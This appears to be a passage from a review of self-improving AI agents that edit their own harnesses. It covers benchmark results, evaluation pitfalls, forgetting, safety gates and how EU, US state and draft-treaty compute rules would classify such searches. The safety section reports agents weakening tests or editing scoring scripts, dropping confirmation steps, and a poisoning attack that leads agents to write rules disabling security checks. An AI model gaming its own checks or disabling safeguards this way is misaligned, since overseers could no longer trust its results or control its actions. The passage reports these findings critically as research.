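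But the original meta agent is a weak baseline. The starting task agent for maths grading scored zero because of its output format, and in most runs the original meta agent failed to produce a working grader in 50 rounds. Some of the gain may therefore come from reliably checking and repairing formats, which is a useful general skill but a fairly basic one.

A longer comparison shows less benefit. When the meta agents could also change themselves, 200 rounds on maths grading gave a median score of 0.640 with the earlier hyperagents and 0.610 with the original one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Experience from other tasks helped early in the search, but there is no clear evidence that it improved the final result.

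In another test, the search started from an existing human-designed grader and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that improvement skills can transfer, but say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. The model, tasks and scorer stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents is also fixed in the main experiments, but the system could change it in preliminary ones.

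### SelfSearch: editing without benchmark scores

A self-editing agent can also learn from the editing itself. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes benchmark tasks and scores from the search. An agent reads records of earlier edits, including the reasoning, tool calls, mistakes and resulting code. It then edits a copy of itself, and the new version makes the next edit. For example, an agent that struggles to read a long record might write a better tool for reading long files, which could also help with ordinary coding.

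The search follows two lines of agents for ten generations. One has instructions to build tools that overcome its limitations, and the other to get better at changing course when something goes wrong. Each can read the other's latest record. Agents can run their own code to check it, but the researchers run benchmarks only after the search has ended, on the last agent from each line, so the scores play no part in choosing those agents.

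The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. In each pair of models, the stronger one made the edits and the cheaper one attempted the tasks.

| Benchmark | Models | Starting agent | Tool-building line | Course-changing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek V4 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.6 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
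| SWE-bench Multilingual | DeepSeek V4 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek V4 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

The average of the two lines beats the starting agent in all six rows. Most of the gains are small for tests of 60 to 120 tasks, but their consistent direction suggests a real effect. The searches cost $6.52 with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek. With a higher reasoning setting and larger limits, one of the DeepSeek agents solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. This tied Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison using the same model.

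Yang and colleagues also ran two searches guided by scores on ten SWE-bench tasks. SelfSearch did about as well as these searches on other tasks and cost less. But a score from ten tasks has a standard error of almost 13 points at a success rate of 80 percent. A very small development set may therefore be no better than none, though a larger one could still be worth its cost.

SelfSearch began with a modified version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent and soon rediscovered some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements. Within two generations, the GPT lineages had added tools for replacing an exact passage and viewing a range of lines. So an agent can find some useful changes just by identifying what makes its own code hard to edit. The newer models' training data may also have included such tools.

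Better models made a larger difference than the search. With those models, the starting agent in SelfSearch solved 75.0 to 81.7 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent reached 50.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two studies used different selections of tasks and somewhat different starting code, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

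### How recursive the systems are

All of these systems are recursive in that an edited agent makes later edits, but they differ in how much of the self-improvement process an agent can change.

| System | What an agent can rewrite | What people fixed, besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and workflow | How to diagnose failures, choose parents and score agents |
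| Hyperagents | The task agent and the whole meta agent | The tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |
| SelfSearch | Its instructions, tools and workflow | The two search directions and the basic loop that runs the model and its tools |

Rewriting more of the process helps only if the new editor makes better edits than the old one. The best evidence comes from comparing each system with a version whose editor never changes. An evolving editor added 11 points to the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench. Hyperagents scored 0.71 on paper review, compared with zero when the editor was fixed. In SelfSearch, an evolving editor added 1.6 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified, or about four and seven more solved tasks in 240 attempts, which could be chance.

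The benefit was largest in the studies that started with the weakest editors. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and the first hyperagent often failed to correct its output format. SelfSearch used much more capable models, which left less room for a better editor to help. The studies differ in too many ways to establish a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with a system that fixes its most obvious handicaps first and then improves more slowly. Self-acceleration would instead require each round to make the next one more productive.

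*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) derives a theoretical limit on such systems. If the model, code repositories and test feedback are fixed resources that a program can call, one fixed program with the same resources could simulate the entire search, including every edit and archived agent. Self-editing therefore can't solve a class of problems that no fixed program with those resources could solve. The limit is very loose in practice because the simulation could be extremely slow, and an edited agent can still be far faster, cheaper or more accurate than the original.

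Zhang and colleagues say that the abilities of the underlying model limit the Darwin Gödel Machine. They suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training scripts and update the model, though the search would then no longer have fixed weights. They left out this retraining because of the computation and complexity involved.

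## Tests with equal budgets and unseen tasks

Many of the gains described so far were measured by comparing the best of many candidates with the starting point, often on the same tasks that the search used to pick the winner. This can overstate the benefit of the search, because part of the winner's score may be luck and because the search may have had many more attempts at the tasks than the starting point. Several studies from 2026 check for one or both of these problems.

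### Why the best score misleads

Suppose a search produces 100 candidates that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 60 percent, and scores each one on its own random sample of 50 tasks. A single score then has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the best candidate will appear to score about

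60 + 2.5 × 6.9 ≈ 77 percent

The search shows a gain of 17 points even though it has improved nothing. On 50 new tasks, the winner would score 60 percent on average. With 500 tasks per candidate instead of 50, the best candidate would still appear to score between 65 and 66 percent.

Real searches usually score all candidates on the same tasks, which narrows the spread of scores, as in the ticket-sorting example. Suppose every candidate always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 10, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20. The true accuracy is still 60 percent, but luck now affects only 20 tasks, and the best of 100 candidates will appear to score about 71 percent.

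Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, but by less than the difference in scores. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks corrects for lucky rollouts but not for overfitting to those tasks.

### Harness search against repeated attempts

A search that runs every task five times has had five chances to solve it. A fair rival is the starting harness with five attempts per task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the benchmark on which Lee and colleagues tested Meta-Harness. Four methods each had a budget of five attempts per task:

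- Parallel sampling runs the starting harness five times independently and picks one of the attempts.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but each new attempt begins with a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution tries five successive harnesses on all the tasks. After each round, a proposer reads the results and revises the harness.
- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

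For harness evolution, Wang and colleagues used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a 2026 method in which one agent diagnoses the rollouts and another edits the harness. They switched off the part of AHE that looks up harnesses other people have tuned for the same benchmark. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the starting harness gave them only a tool for shell commands.

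The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the three models and two runs. In the version without tests, the models judged their own attempts. In the version with tests, the benchmark's tests guided the revisions and determined the final answer or harness. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
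|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | Not applicable |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, parallel sampling raised all three models' scores, while harness evolution slightly lowered them on average, with GPT-5.4 falling from 75.3 to 69.7 percent.

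With tests, the pass@1 scores of parallel sampling (82.0) and harness evolution (69.7) measure different things. The tests pick parallel sampling's answer, so its score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passed, while harness evolution's score is the success rate of single attempts. Pass@5 is computed the same way for both methods, and on it parallel sampling leads by 3 points overall. That lead comes from GPT-5.4 mini, where parallel sampling is ahead by 9.5 points. With Opus it is ahead by 1.6, and with GPT-5.4 harness evolution is ahead by 2.2.

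Parallel sampling with tests also needs a test and five attempts for every new task. A better harness would help on the first attempt, even on tasks without a test, but only if it works on new tasks. To check this, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing between harnesses and 34 for the final test. The starting harness and the evolved one both averaged 63.2 percent on those 34. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the budget to ten with Opus didn't help either.

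Each harness made only 204 attempts on the held-out tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of several points. Ten tasks are also a weak basis for choosing a harness, and the search ran for only five or ten rounds, while a typical Meta-Harness run tries about 60 harnesses.

AHE did better in a longer experiment. *Beneath the Surface* ran it and three other methods for 20 generations with GPT-5.4, on Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of banking tasks, and tried every task eight times with both the starting and final agents. On tasks not used in the search, the success rate rose for 10 of the 16 evolved agents, including all four AHE agents, which improved by roughly 3 to 8 points. But each test set had fewer than 30 tasks, and the experiment didn't compare these methods with using the same budget for repeated attempts.

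Gains on the search tasks may not carry over to unseen tasks, perhaps because some edits only record facts specific to one task. In one task in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the agent had to repair a damaged database. It opened the database before copying its log, which destroyed the log. Harness scaling then added a rule to copy the log first, and the next attempt passed. For another task, harness scaling recorded which version of a program to install. Wang and colleagues argue that a competent agent can often discover such facts within a single attempt. Harness edits did not solve the tasks that needed deep domain knowledge.

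### Long games, where changing the harness helped

Agents already do well on Terminal-Bench with little more than a shell, so a better harness may have little to add. Wang and colleagues therefore turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the agent sees a coloured grid and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a person:

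level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25. Agents played the 25 public games with up to 2,000 actions per game. They started with VISTA, a harness designed for visual games, and could change different parts of it while playing.

| What the agent can change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
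| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Changing the full harness raised the score by about 80 percent with either model. Opus did better on 19 of the 25 games and worse on four. In each game it wrote about 11 small tools, such as one that listed the differences between two frames, and ran them 132 times in total. In the games where tools helped most compared with memory alone, the agent's main difficulty was identifying what was on the grid, which code can do more reliably than a model can from an image.

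The budget counts only actions in the game, not reasoning or running tools, so the agents that wrote tools may have used more computation. A second test, on five simulation games from the EdgeBench benchmark, gave each agent 12 hours, including the time it spent revising its harness. The gains were smaller under this stricter limit. Scores rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

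In both tests, the agent adapted its harness to one game at a time. The results show that writing tools is a good way to use a budget on a long, unfamiliar task with frequent feedback. The experiments did not test whether a harness that improved on some games would also do better on others.

### How much comes from reading failures

GEPA, Meta-Harness and AHE are based on the assumption that a proposer writes better candidates after studying what went wrong. A search could also improve by trying many texts and keeping the best. Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, separated these two effects in a pre-registered study, in which they fixed the main comparisons and decision rules before seeing the data.

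In Mitra and Saluja's main experiment, a larger model wrote notes for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with fixed weights. One version of the writer read the small model's mistakes. The control version had the same prompts, budget limits and scores on its drafts, but read a fixed sentence instead of the mistakes. Mitra and Saluja then tested the notes on 2,997 generated customer-service decisions, such as whether to change an address or ask the customer first.

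| Notes | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| None (standard harness) | 70.3 |
| From the search without failure traces | 76.8 |
| From the search with failure traces | 80.9 |

Trying notes and keeping the better ones produced about 60 percent of the improvement. Reading the mistakes added 4.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 5.7. The researchers had said in advance that a gain of 5 points would be worthwhile. Both writers had descriptions that stated the rules the agent should follow, so the experiment measures how well a writer can phrase a known rule. The traces might matter more when a writer has to discover an unknown rule from failures, which is harder.

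The notes brought no demonstrated improvement in full conversations. The agent completed 82.9 percent of them with the standard harness and 81.6 percent with the notes, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.9 to +3.3 points. The generated decisions had tested for one mistake, changing the items in an order before the address. With the notes, the number of conversations with this mistake fell from six to zero, but there were 456 conversations, so correcting all six could have raised the success rate by at most 1.3 points.

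A further experiment, on a benchmark for using software tools, shows selection bias. Mitra and Saluja screened individual lessons by switching them on and off at random over 2,820 runs on 60 test items. None of the eight lessons based on mistakes passed. One lesson from the control search passed, with an estimated gain of 4.9 points. It told the agent to run `pwd`, which shows the current directory, whenever the agent didn't know where it was. On 240 held-out items, its estimated effect was −0.3 points, with an interval of −3.7 to +3.1.

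With a neutral note, the agent scored 4.5 points higher than with the standard harness on the same held-out items. The note told the agent that it could call functions and should handle each request, but gave no procedure. The gain was larger than with either set of learned lessons, though Mitra and Saluja treat this comparison as exploratory because they hadn't planned it. The result still suggests that adding almost any text can shift a small model's score, and that a learned prompt should have to beat a neutral one.

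The benchmark was also badly flawed. Two models reviewed it independently, without seeing the agent's answers, and found clear defects in 146 of the 240 held-out items. Nearly all of these defects would make the scorer mark a correct response as wrong. On the remaining items, the neutral note's lead shrank to 3.4 points, with an interval that includes zero, and both sets of lessons scored about 6 points below the standard harness.

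### Lost tasks and forgotten skills

An agent's average success rate can rise even as it loses tasks that it used to solve. In *Beneath the Surface*, all 16 evolved agents solved some tasks that the starting agent had failed in all eight attempts. All 16 also failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the starting agent had solved at least once. One agent's success rate rose by 5.2 points although it lost ten tasks.

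Some of this turnover is due to chance. An agent with a 10 percent success rate on a task has a 57 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If two identical agents each made eight attempts, about a quarter of the time the first would solve the task and the second would not, which would be counted as a loss. The count of lost tasks therefore overstates the damage, though some of the losses may be real.

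In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) found larger losses when they optimized a coding agent's harness for one type of task and then for another. The three types were repairing bugs, writing tests that expose a bug, and adding features. Meta-Harness raised the success rate on 50 repair tasks from 82.0 to 94.0 percent, but after five further rounds on adding features, the agent solved 32.0 percent of the same repair tasks. With both AHE and Meta-Harness, the agent lost nearly all its ability to repair bugs when the second type of task was writing tests.

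Zhao and colleagues examined the tasks that had gone from pass to fail and traced 87.1 percent of the failures to checks that suited only the newer job. For example, a harness for writing tests may refuse to submit anything except a test file, which makes it useless for repairs. The model can still fix the bug, so restoring the old harness would restore performance on repairs. A program that chose a harness for each type of task could preserve performance on both.

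Changes to an agent can also lower its accuracy on unrelated tasks. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent with unchanged weights revised its own harness to improve its general performance. Its accuracy rose from 65.2 to 73.2 percent on the GPQA Diamond science questions but fell from 82.0 to 77.2 percent on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions.

### Weaker safety behaviour

A search that scores only task success does not select for caution. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful changes in self-improving agents and describes the problem as pervasive. All the models it tested became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, and one agent that used to avoid phishing websites lost that caution completely. These results come from self-training, which changes the weights, so they can't show what happens when only the harness changes.

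Evidence on agents with fixed weights comes from work on memory and saved rules. Mitra and Saluja cite *The Memory Trap*, a 2026 study in which agents with memories of harmless sessions later skipped confirmation in high-stakes tasks. Shah and Kathrotia describe an attack that plants harmful material in a few of the tasks an agent learns from. The agent then writes permanent rules that switch off security checks, even on later, harmless tasks. Shah and Kathrotia also cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests or edited scoring scripts that they had permission to change.

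Mitra and Saluja's lesson screen rejected four customer-service lessons that told the agent to ask or confirm again, because each lowered accuracy in at least one kind of situation. The rejections may well have been right, since needless questions annoy customers. But if a benchmark contains few cases where confirmation prevents serious harm, a search will tend to remove instructions to confirm. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend enforcing safety limits in code that the agent can't edit, and retesting archived harnesses whenever the safety rules change.

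### Gates, modular edits and complexity limits

Developers now restrict the edits that a harness search can make or keep. A validation gate accepts an edit only if the edited harness passes checks on tasks that the proposer didn't use. Modular editing changes one part of the harness at a time to avoid side effects, such as a new output filter removing an error message that another part needs. Complexity limits cap the size of an edit or the number of tokens the agent may use per task.

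Shah and Kathrotia report two results from other work. Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI) shrinks the permitted size of edits over time and rejects rules about specific tasks. In tests of RRSI, an unrestricted search scored highest on its development tasks but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks, and it more than doubled token use. In tests of ModularRSI, editing every module at once produced a harness that did worse than the original on held-out terminal tasks.

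They also ran their own experiment on 60 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The search used 12 tasks for development and 8 for validation. The remaining 40 were for the final test, and half of those came from a software project that the search had not used. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the agent, and stronger Gemini models wrote the edits.

| Method | Held-out tasks solved (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
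| Starting harness | 5.0 | 114,800 |
| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 5.0 | 237,600 |
| Added written rules only | 2.5 | 60,500 |
| Full rewrite without a gate | 42.5 | 451,600 |
| Modular edits with a gate and token limit | 40.0 | 46,700 |

Repeated attempts did not help here because the agent kept filling its context with long files. It also ignored a written rule against finishing without making a change, but code that blocked the exit worked. The gate accepted three module edits and rejected one that raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. The rejected edit had improved the development score, but it lowered the validation score and exceeded the token limit.

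The two best methods differ by one task out of 40, so the experiment shows no gain in accuracy from the restrictions. Their benefit is that they cut token use to about a tenth. They may also have helped the harness transfer. With the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the modular version solved 37.5 percent of the tasks, the full rewrite 30.0 percent and the starting harness 10.0 percent.

The starting harness was unusually poor, though, because it allowed only 12 turns and never shortened old output. Mini-SWE-Agent, another minimal harness, solved 82.0 percent of the repair tasks chosen by Zhao and colleagues, with a different model and a set of verified tasks that is easier to compare. Much of the gain in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment may therefore come from removing handicaps that most existing harnesses don't have.

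Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled test in *RobustSGPO*. Their agents propose ideas for improving a recommendation system. A gate runs each candidate harness and the current one three times on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and accepts the candidate only if its average score is more than 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale. An edit may change at most 120 lines. RobustSGPO adds further controls by deciding in advance which agents to change and how, rejecting edits that touch anything else, and keeping good earlier versions as starting points.

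With these controls, the system completed 24 of 30 held-out tasks, compared with 18 without them. With 20 million tokens each, the version with the controls had a quality score of 4.14 and the version without them 3.77. Both versions had the gate and the limit on edit size, so the gain comes from planning the edits and reusing earlier versions. After a switch to a different family of tasks, the score on the original tasks fell by 0.15 points with the controls and 0.33 without them. The study compared versions of one method in one workflow and did not test a competing method that used its tokens for repeated attempts.

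A strict gate can also reject the best candidate. *Beneath the Surface* replayed old decisions under a stricter rule that required a higher average and almost no losses on individual tasks. The original rules had kept the best candidate in 15 of 16 groups, but the stricter rule kept it in only six. The paper then proposes a milder approach that diagnoses failures better and breaks ties in favour of candidates with fewer losses or lower costs. This approach raised success rates by 3.5 to 7.9 points over the starting agents, more than any of the four original methods, but each agent still lost between one and five tasks. Its design draws on earlier runs on the same two benchmarks, which probably gives it an advantage.

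A gate decides which edits a search keeps. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes passing a gate from improving later work, which must be shown on comparable tasks that played no part in the gate's decision. The `pwd` lesson passed a demanding gate but did not improve results on such tasks.

### Which gains carry over

How well improvements transfer to new tasks depends heavily on how similar those tasks are to the old ones. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let ACE, AHE and Hyperagents improve on each of six games, for 18 pairs of method and game, and measured how far the improvements transferred.

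| Test | Pairs with a higher score, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Earlier instances again, during the search | 10 |
| New instances at the same difficulty | 16 |
| Harder instances of the same game | 14 |
| A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 |

Most gains extended to new instances, and many to harder ones. Gains carried over to a different game in nine of 18 cases, which is no better than chance. In the other eight pairs, scores fell on instances the agent had already seen, perhaps partly because those tests were run before the search had finished. Some tests used only five tasks, so the counts are more informative than any single score.

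The gain also depends on the agent's starting ability. Shah and Kathrotia summarize experiments in which very weak models struggled to follow the guidance in an improved harness, models of middling ability gained the most, and the strongest benefited mainly on long, complex tasks. This agrees with the large held-out gains that Yang, Zhao and colleagues found for small models on routine office work, and with the lack of any gain for the stronger agents on Terminal-Bench.

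Automated search is most promising for narrow, recurring work where the agent keeps failing for reasons that code can fix, such as losing track of files or stopping too early. The search also needs a reliable scorer and enough development tasks to tell a good candidate from a lucky one. For a strong agent facing varied tasks, the evidence so far favours spending the same budget on several attempts at each task instead of on search, especially when a test can identify the right answer.

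## How laws and treaty proposals on AI training would classify these searches

Most rules for highly capable AI models apply once the computation used to train a model passes a set limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the main limits in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none imposes a duty on inference, which means running a finished model. A search with fixed weights consists almost entirely of inference. Its legal status therefore depends on how each rule defines training, and on provisions that apply whether or not anyone trains a model.

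This section uses two hypothetical searches as test cases. They are the same size, and neither changes the model's weights. In the hiring search, a company licenses a model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights used to process each token) for an agent that screens job applications. A program tries 200 harnesses on 500 past applications and keeps the best one. In the laboratory search, the model's developer tries 200 harnesses on 500 tasks to build a better general research agent.

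### How much computation a search uses

A forward pass, in which the model processes a token, takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. For N active parameters and D tokens,

FLOP ≈ 2 × N × D

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token at inference. Training uses about three times as much per token because the backward pass adds another 4 FLOP per parameter, so training N active parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP in total.

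Each search has 200 × 500 = 100,000 rollouts. If a rollout averages 100,000 tokens, the search processes 10¹⁰ tokens and uses 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table shows how large a search on this model would have to be to reach each limit if a regulator counted its forward passes as training.

| Limit | FLOP | Tokens | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: monitoring starts | 10²² | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 500,000 |
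| Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 million |
| Draft treaty: ban on any training run | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 50 million |
| EU: presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 500 million |
| California: frontier model | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 billion |

Both hypothetical searches use a fifth of the FLOP set as the lowest limit. Published searches were smaller. Promptbreeder's 301 million tokens would have taken about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on this model, and a Meta-Harness run with 60 harnesses at 10 million tokens each would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁰. Reaching 10²³ FLOP would take 50 times as many rollouts as either hypothetical search and would cost $500,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

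These figures are rough. The formula leaves out the extra computation for attention, which grows with the length of the context. But a token count from a bill can overstate the computation, because an agent resends its whole history to the model at every turn, and a provider that caches earlier results doesn't recompute those tokens. The figures also exclude the proposer's own tokens.

### The EU threshold for models

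Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

Recital 111, part of the explanatory text at the front of the act, counts computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A developer that runs the laboratory search before releasing the model intends to get better results from it, which is an argument for counting the search.

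The argument against is stronger. Article 51(2) covers only computation used for training, and all three examples either change weights or produce data for changing them. The act also distinguishes models from AI systems. According to Recital 97, a model becomes an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A harness is more like one of these components than like a model. The classification is least clear when a developer releases a model together with a system prompt found by search, because customers receive the two as one product.

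The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as the recital does. They also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rough test, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the training compute for its modification exceeds a third of the original model's. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model above the 10²⁵ limit, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,700 times as much as the hiring search uses. The hiring company would be far below that figure even if its forward passes counted, and they probably don't, since it modified no model.

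*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more exact test. It is an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, which neither search does, or if it creates "model-specific inputs that depend on the current model state". Taken alone, the second condition could cover a harness search, because the proposer writes each harness after reading this particular model's failures. But Erben and colleagues explain that they mean inputs for gradient updates, and they exclude gains from techniques that leave the parameters unchanged. They also exclude inference methods that companies adopt downstream, such as picking the best of several answers, unless a developer builds them into training.

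The answer changes if the laboratory later trains its model on successful rollouts from the search. This is distillation, and the training clearly counts, but it is less clear whether generating the rollouts does too. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse, but they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation. They also point out that developers often generate many answers and keep only a few, so a regulator has to decide whether to count the discarded ones. If the laboratory trains only on the 500 rollouts from the winning harness, counting just those adds 10¹⁹ FLOP, while counting every rollout in the search adds 200 times as much.

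None of these choices would matter much to the threshold, because the whole search is 0.02 percent of 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting it would change the status only of a model already almost at the limit. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. A good harness can raise performance a great deal with very little computation, as the $20 searches for small office-work models showed, so redefining training compute to include searches would not make the threshold track these gains.

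### Substantial modification of a system

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the harness as well as the model. The act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system or putting it into service. The assessment checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

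Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a later change to a system is a "substantial modification" if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A company that makes such a change to another firm's high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider.

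This definition doesn't depend on how much computation the search used or whether the weights changed. Suppose the winning harness in the hiring search no longer sends doubtful applications to a person, because the reviews took time and didn't raise the score. That change affects human oversight, so it would probably be a substantial modification even if only one line was deleted. A harness whose only change is to fix date formats probably wouldn't qualify.

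Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance for systems that "continue to learn" after release. To use this exemption, a provider could describe the search in its first assessment, limit it to certain prompts and lock the code that requests human review. But it is uncertain whether a system with fixed weights "continues to learn" in the article's sense, and it is hard to see how a provider could determine in advance what an open-ended search over code will write. A narrow search over instructions and examples, like MIPROv2's, fits the exemption better than one that can rewrite the whole agent.

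The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Unlike the EU recital, this definition does not limit the total to operations performed before deployment.

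On the better reading, the laboratory's search is not a material modification. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and the items here, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change a model's weights. The whole clause also explains how to count computation used in training. One could argue that a new harness qualifies because it can change what the model accomplishes more than a round of fine-tuning does. Counting the search would add computation equal to 0.002 percent of the threshold. The hiring company falls outside the act either way, because it has not trained a frontier model.

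Two other duties could still affect the laboratory. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. A large developer could commit to reporting major harness changes, or could limit the test to changes in weights. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, and the laboratory's search is internal use.

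New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made from them by "knowledge distillation" at a cost above $5 million. That version could have covered a company that trained a smaller model on the output of an agent found by search, but it would not have covered a company for the search alone. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, so both states would probably classify a harness search the same way.

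### The draft treaty

Existing laws use compute limits to decide who has to report and test, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose using them to stop development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Their November 2025 draft would put a coalition led by the US and China in charge of the world's AI chips. No government has adopted it, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

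The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques from an approved list. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which includes all further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues chose that lower limit because people already have copies of many openly released models, so the treaty can't stop people from using those models but can stop them from making large modifications.

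The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" with "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Parameters here are the numbers that control how information moves through a neural network, such as weights. A prompt or a rule that stops an agent after 40 turns is not a parameter in this sense, so the definition does not seem to cover the laboratory's work, despite the word "search". The definition also includes large hyperparameter searches (searches over settings), but only those "that update parameters". Elsewhere the draft excludes prompting by name from the methods used to create frontier models.

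Under this wording, evolution strategies on weights count as training, although they use no backpropagation. Autoresearch counts too, because its scorer trains a small model for every candidate, but it uses very little compute. Its 700 five-minute experiments would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total if each ran at full speed on one H100, a common AI chip. Soft prompts are harder to classify, because gradient descent tunes them but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

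Both hypothetical searches therefore fall outside the limits on training, and would even at 50 or 5,000 times their size. The treaty's research restrictions might still cover the laboratory search, because it seeks a better general research agent. Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) but allows work on particular applications, which clearly includes the hiring search.

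The article's list of restricted work includes better methods for training general-purpose systems, along with decentralized training, chip manufacturing and chip design, but not better methods for using a trained model. However, the list only gives examples, and in the commentary Scher and colleagues extend the ban to advances in inference algorithms. They also warn that a discovery that made much better use of inference could endanger the treaty with little notice. The laboratory search aims for that kind of improvement, so the commentary suggests the treaty would restrict it.

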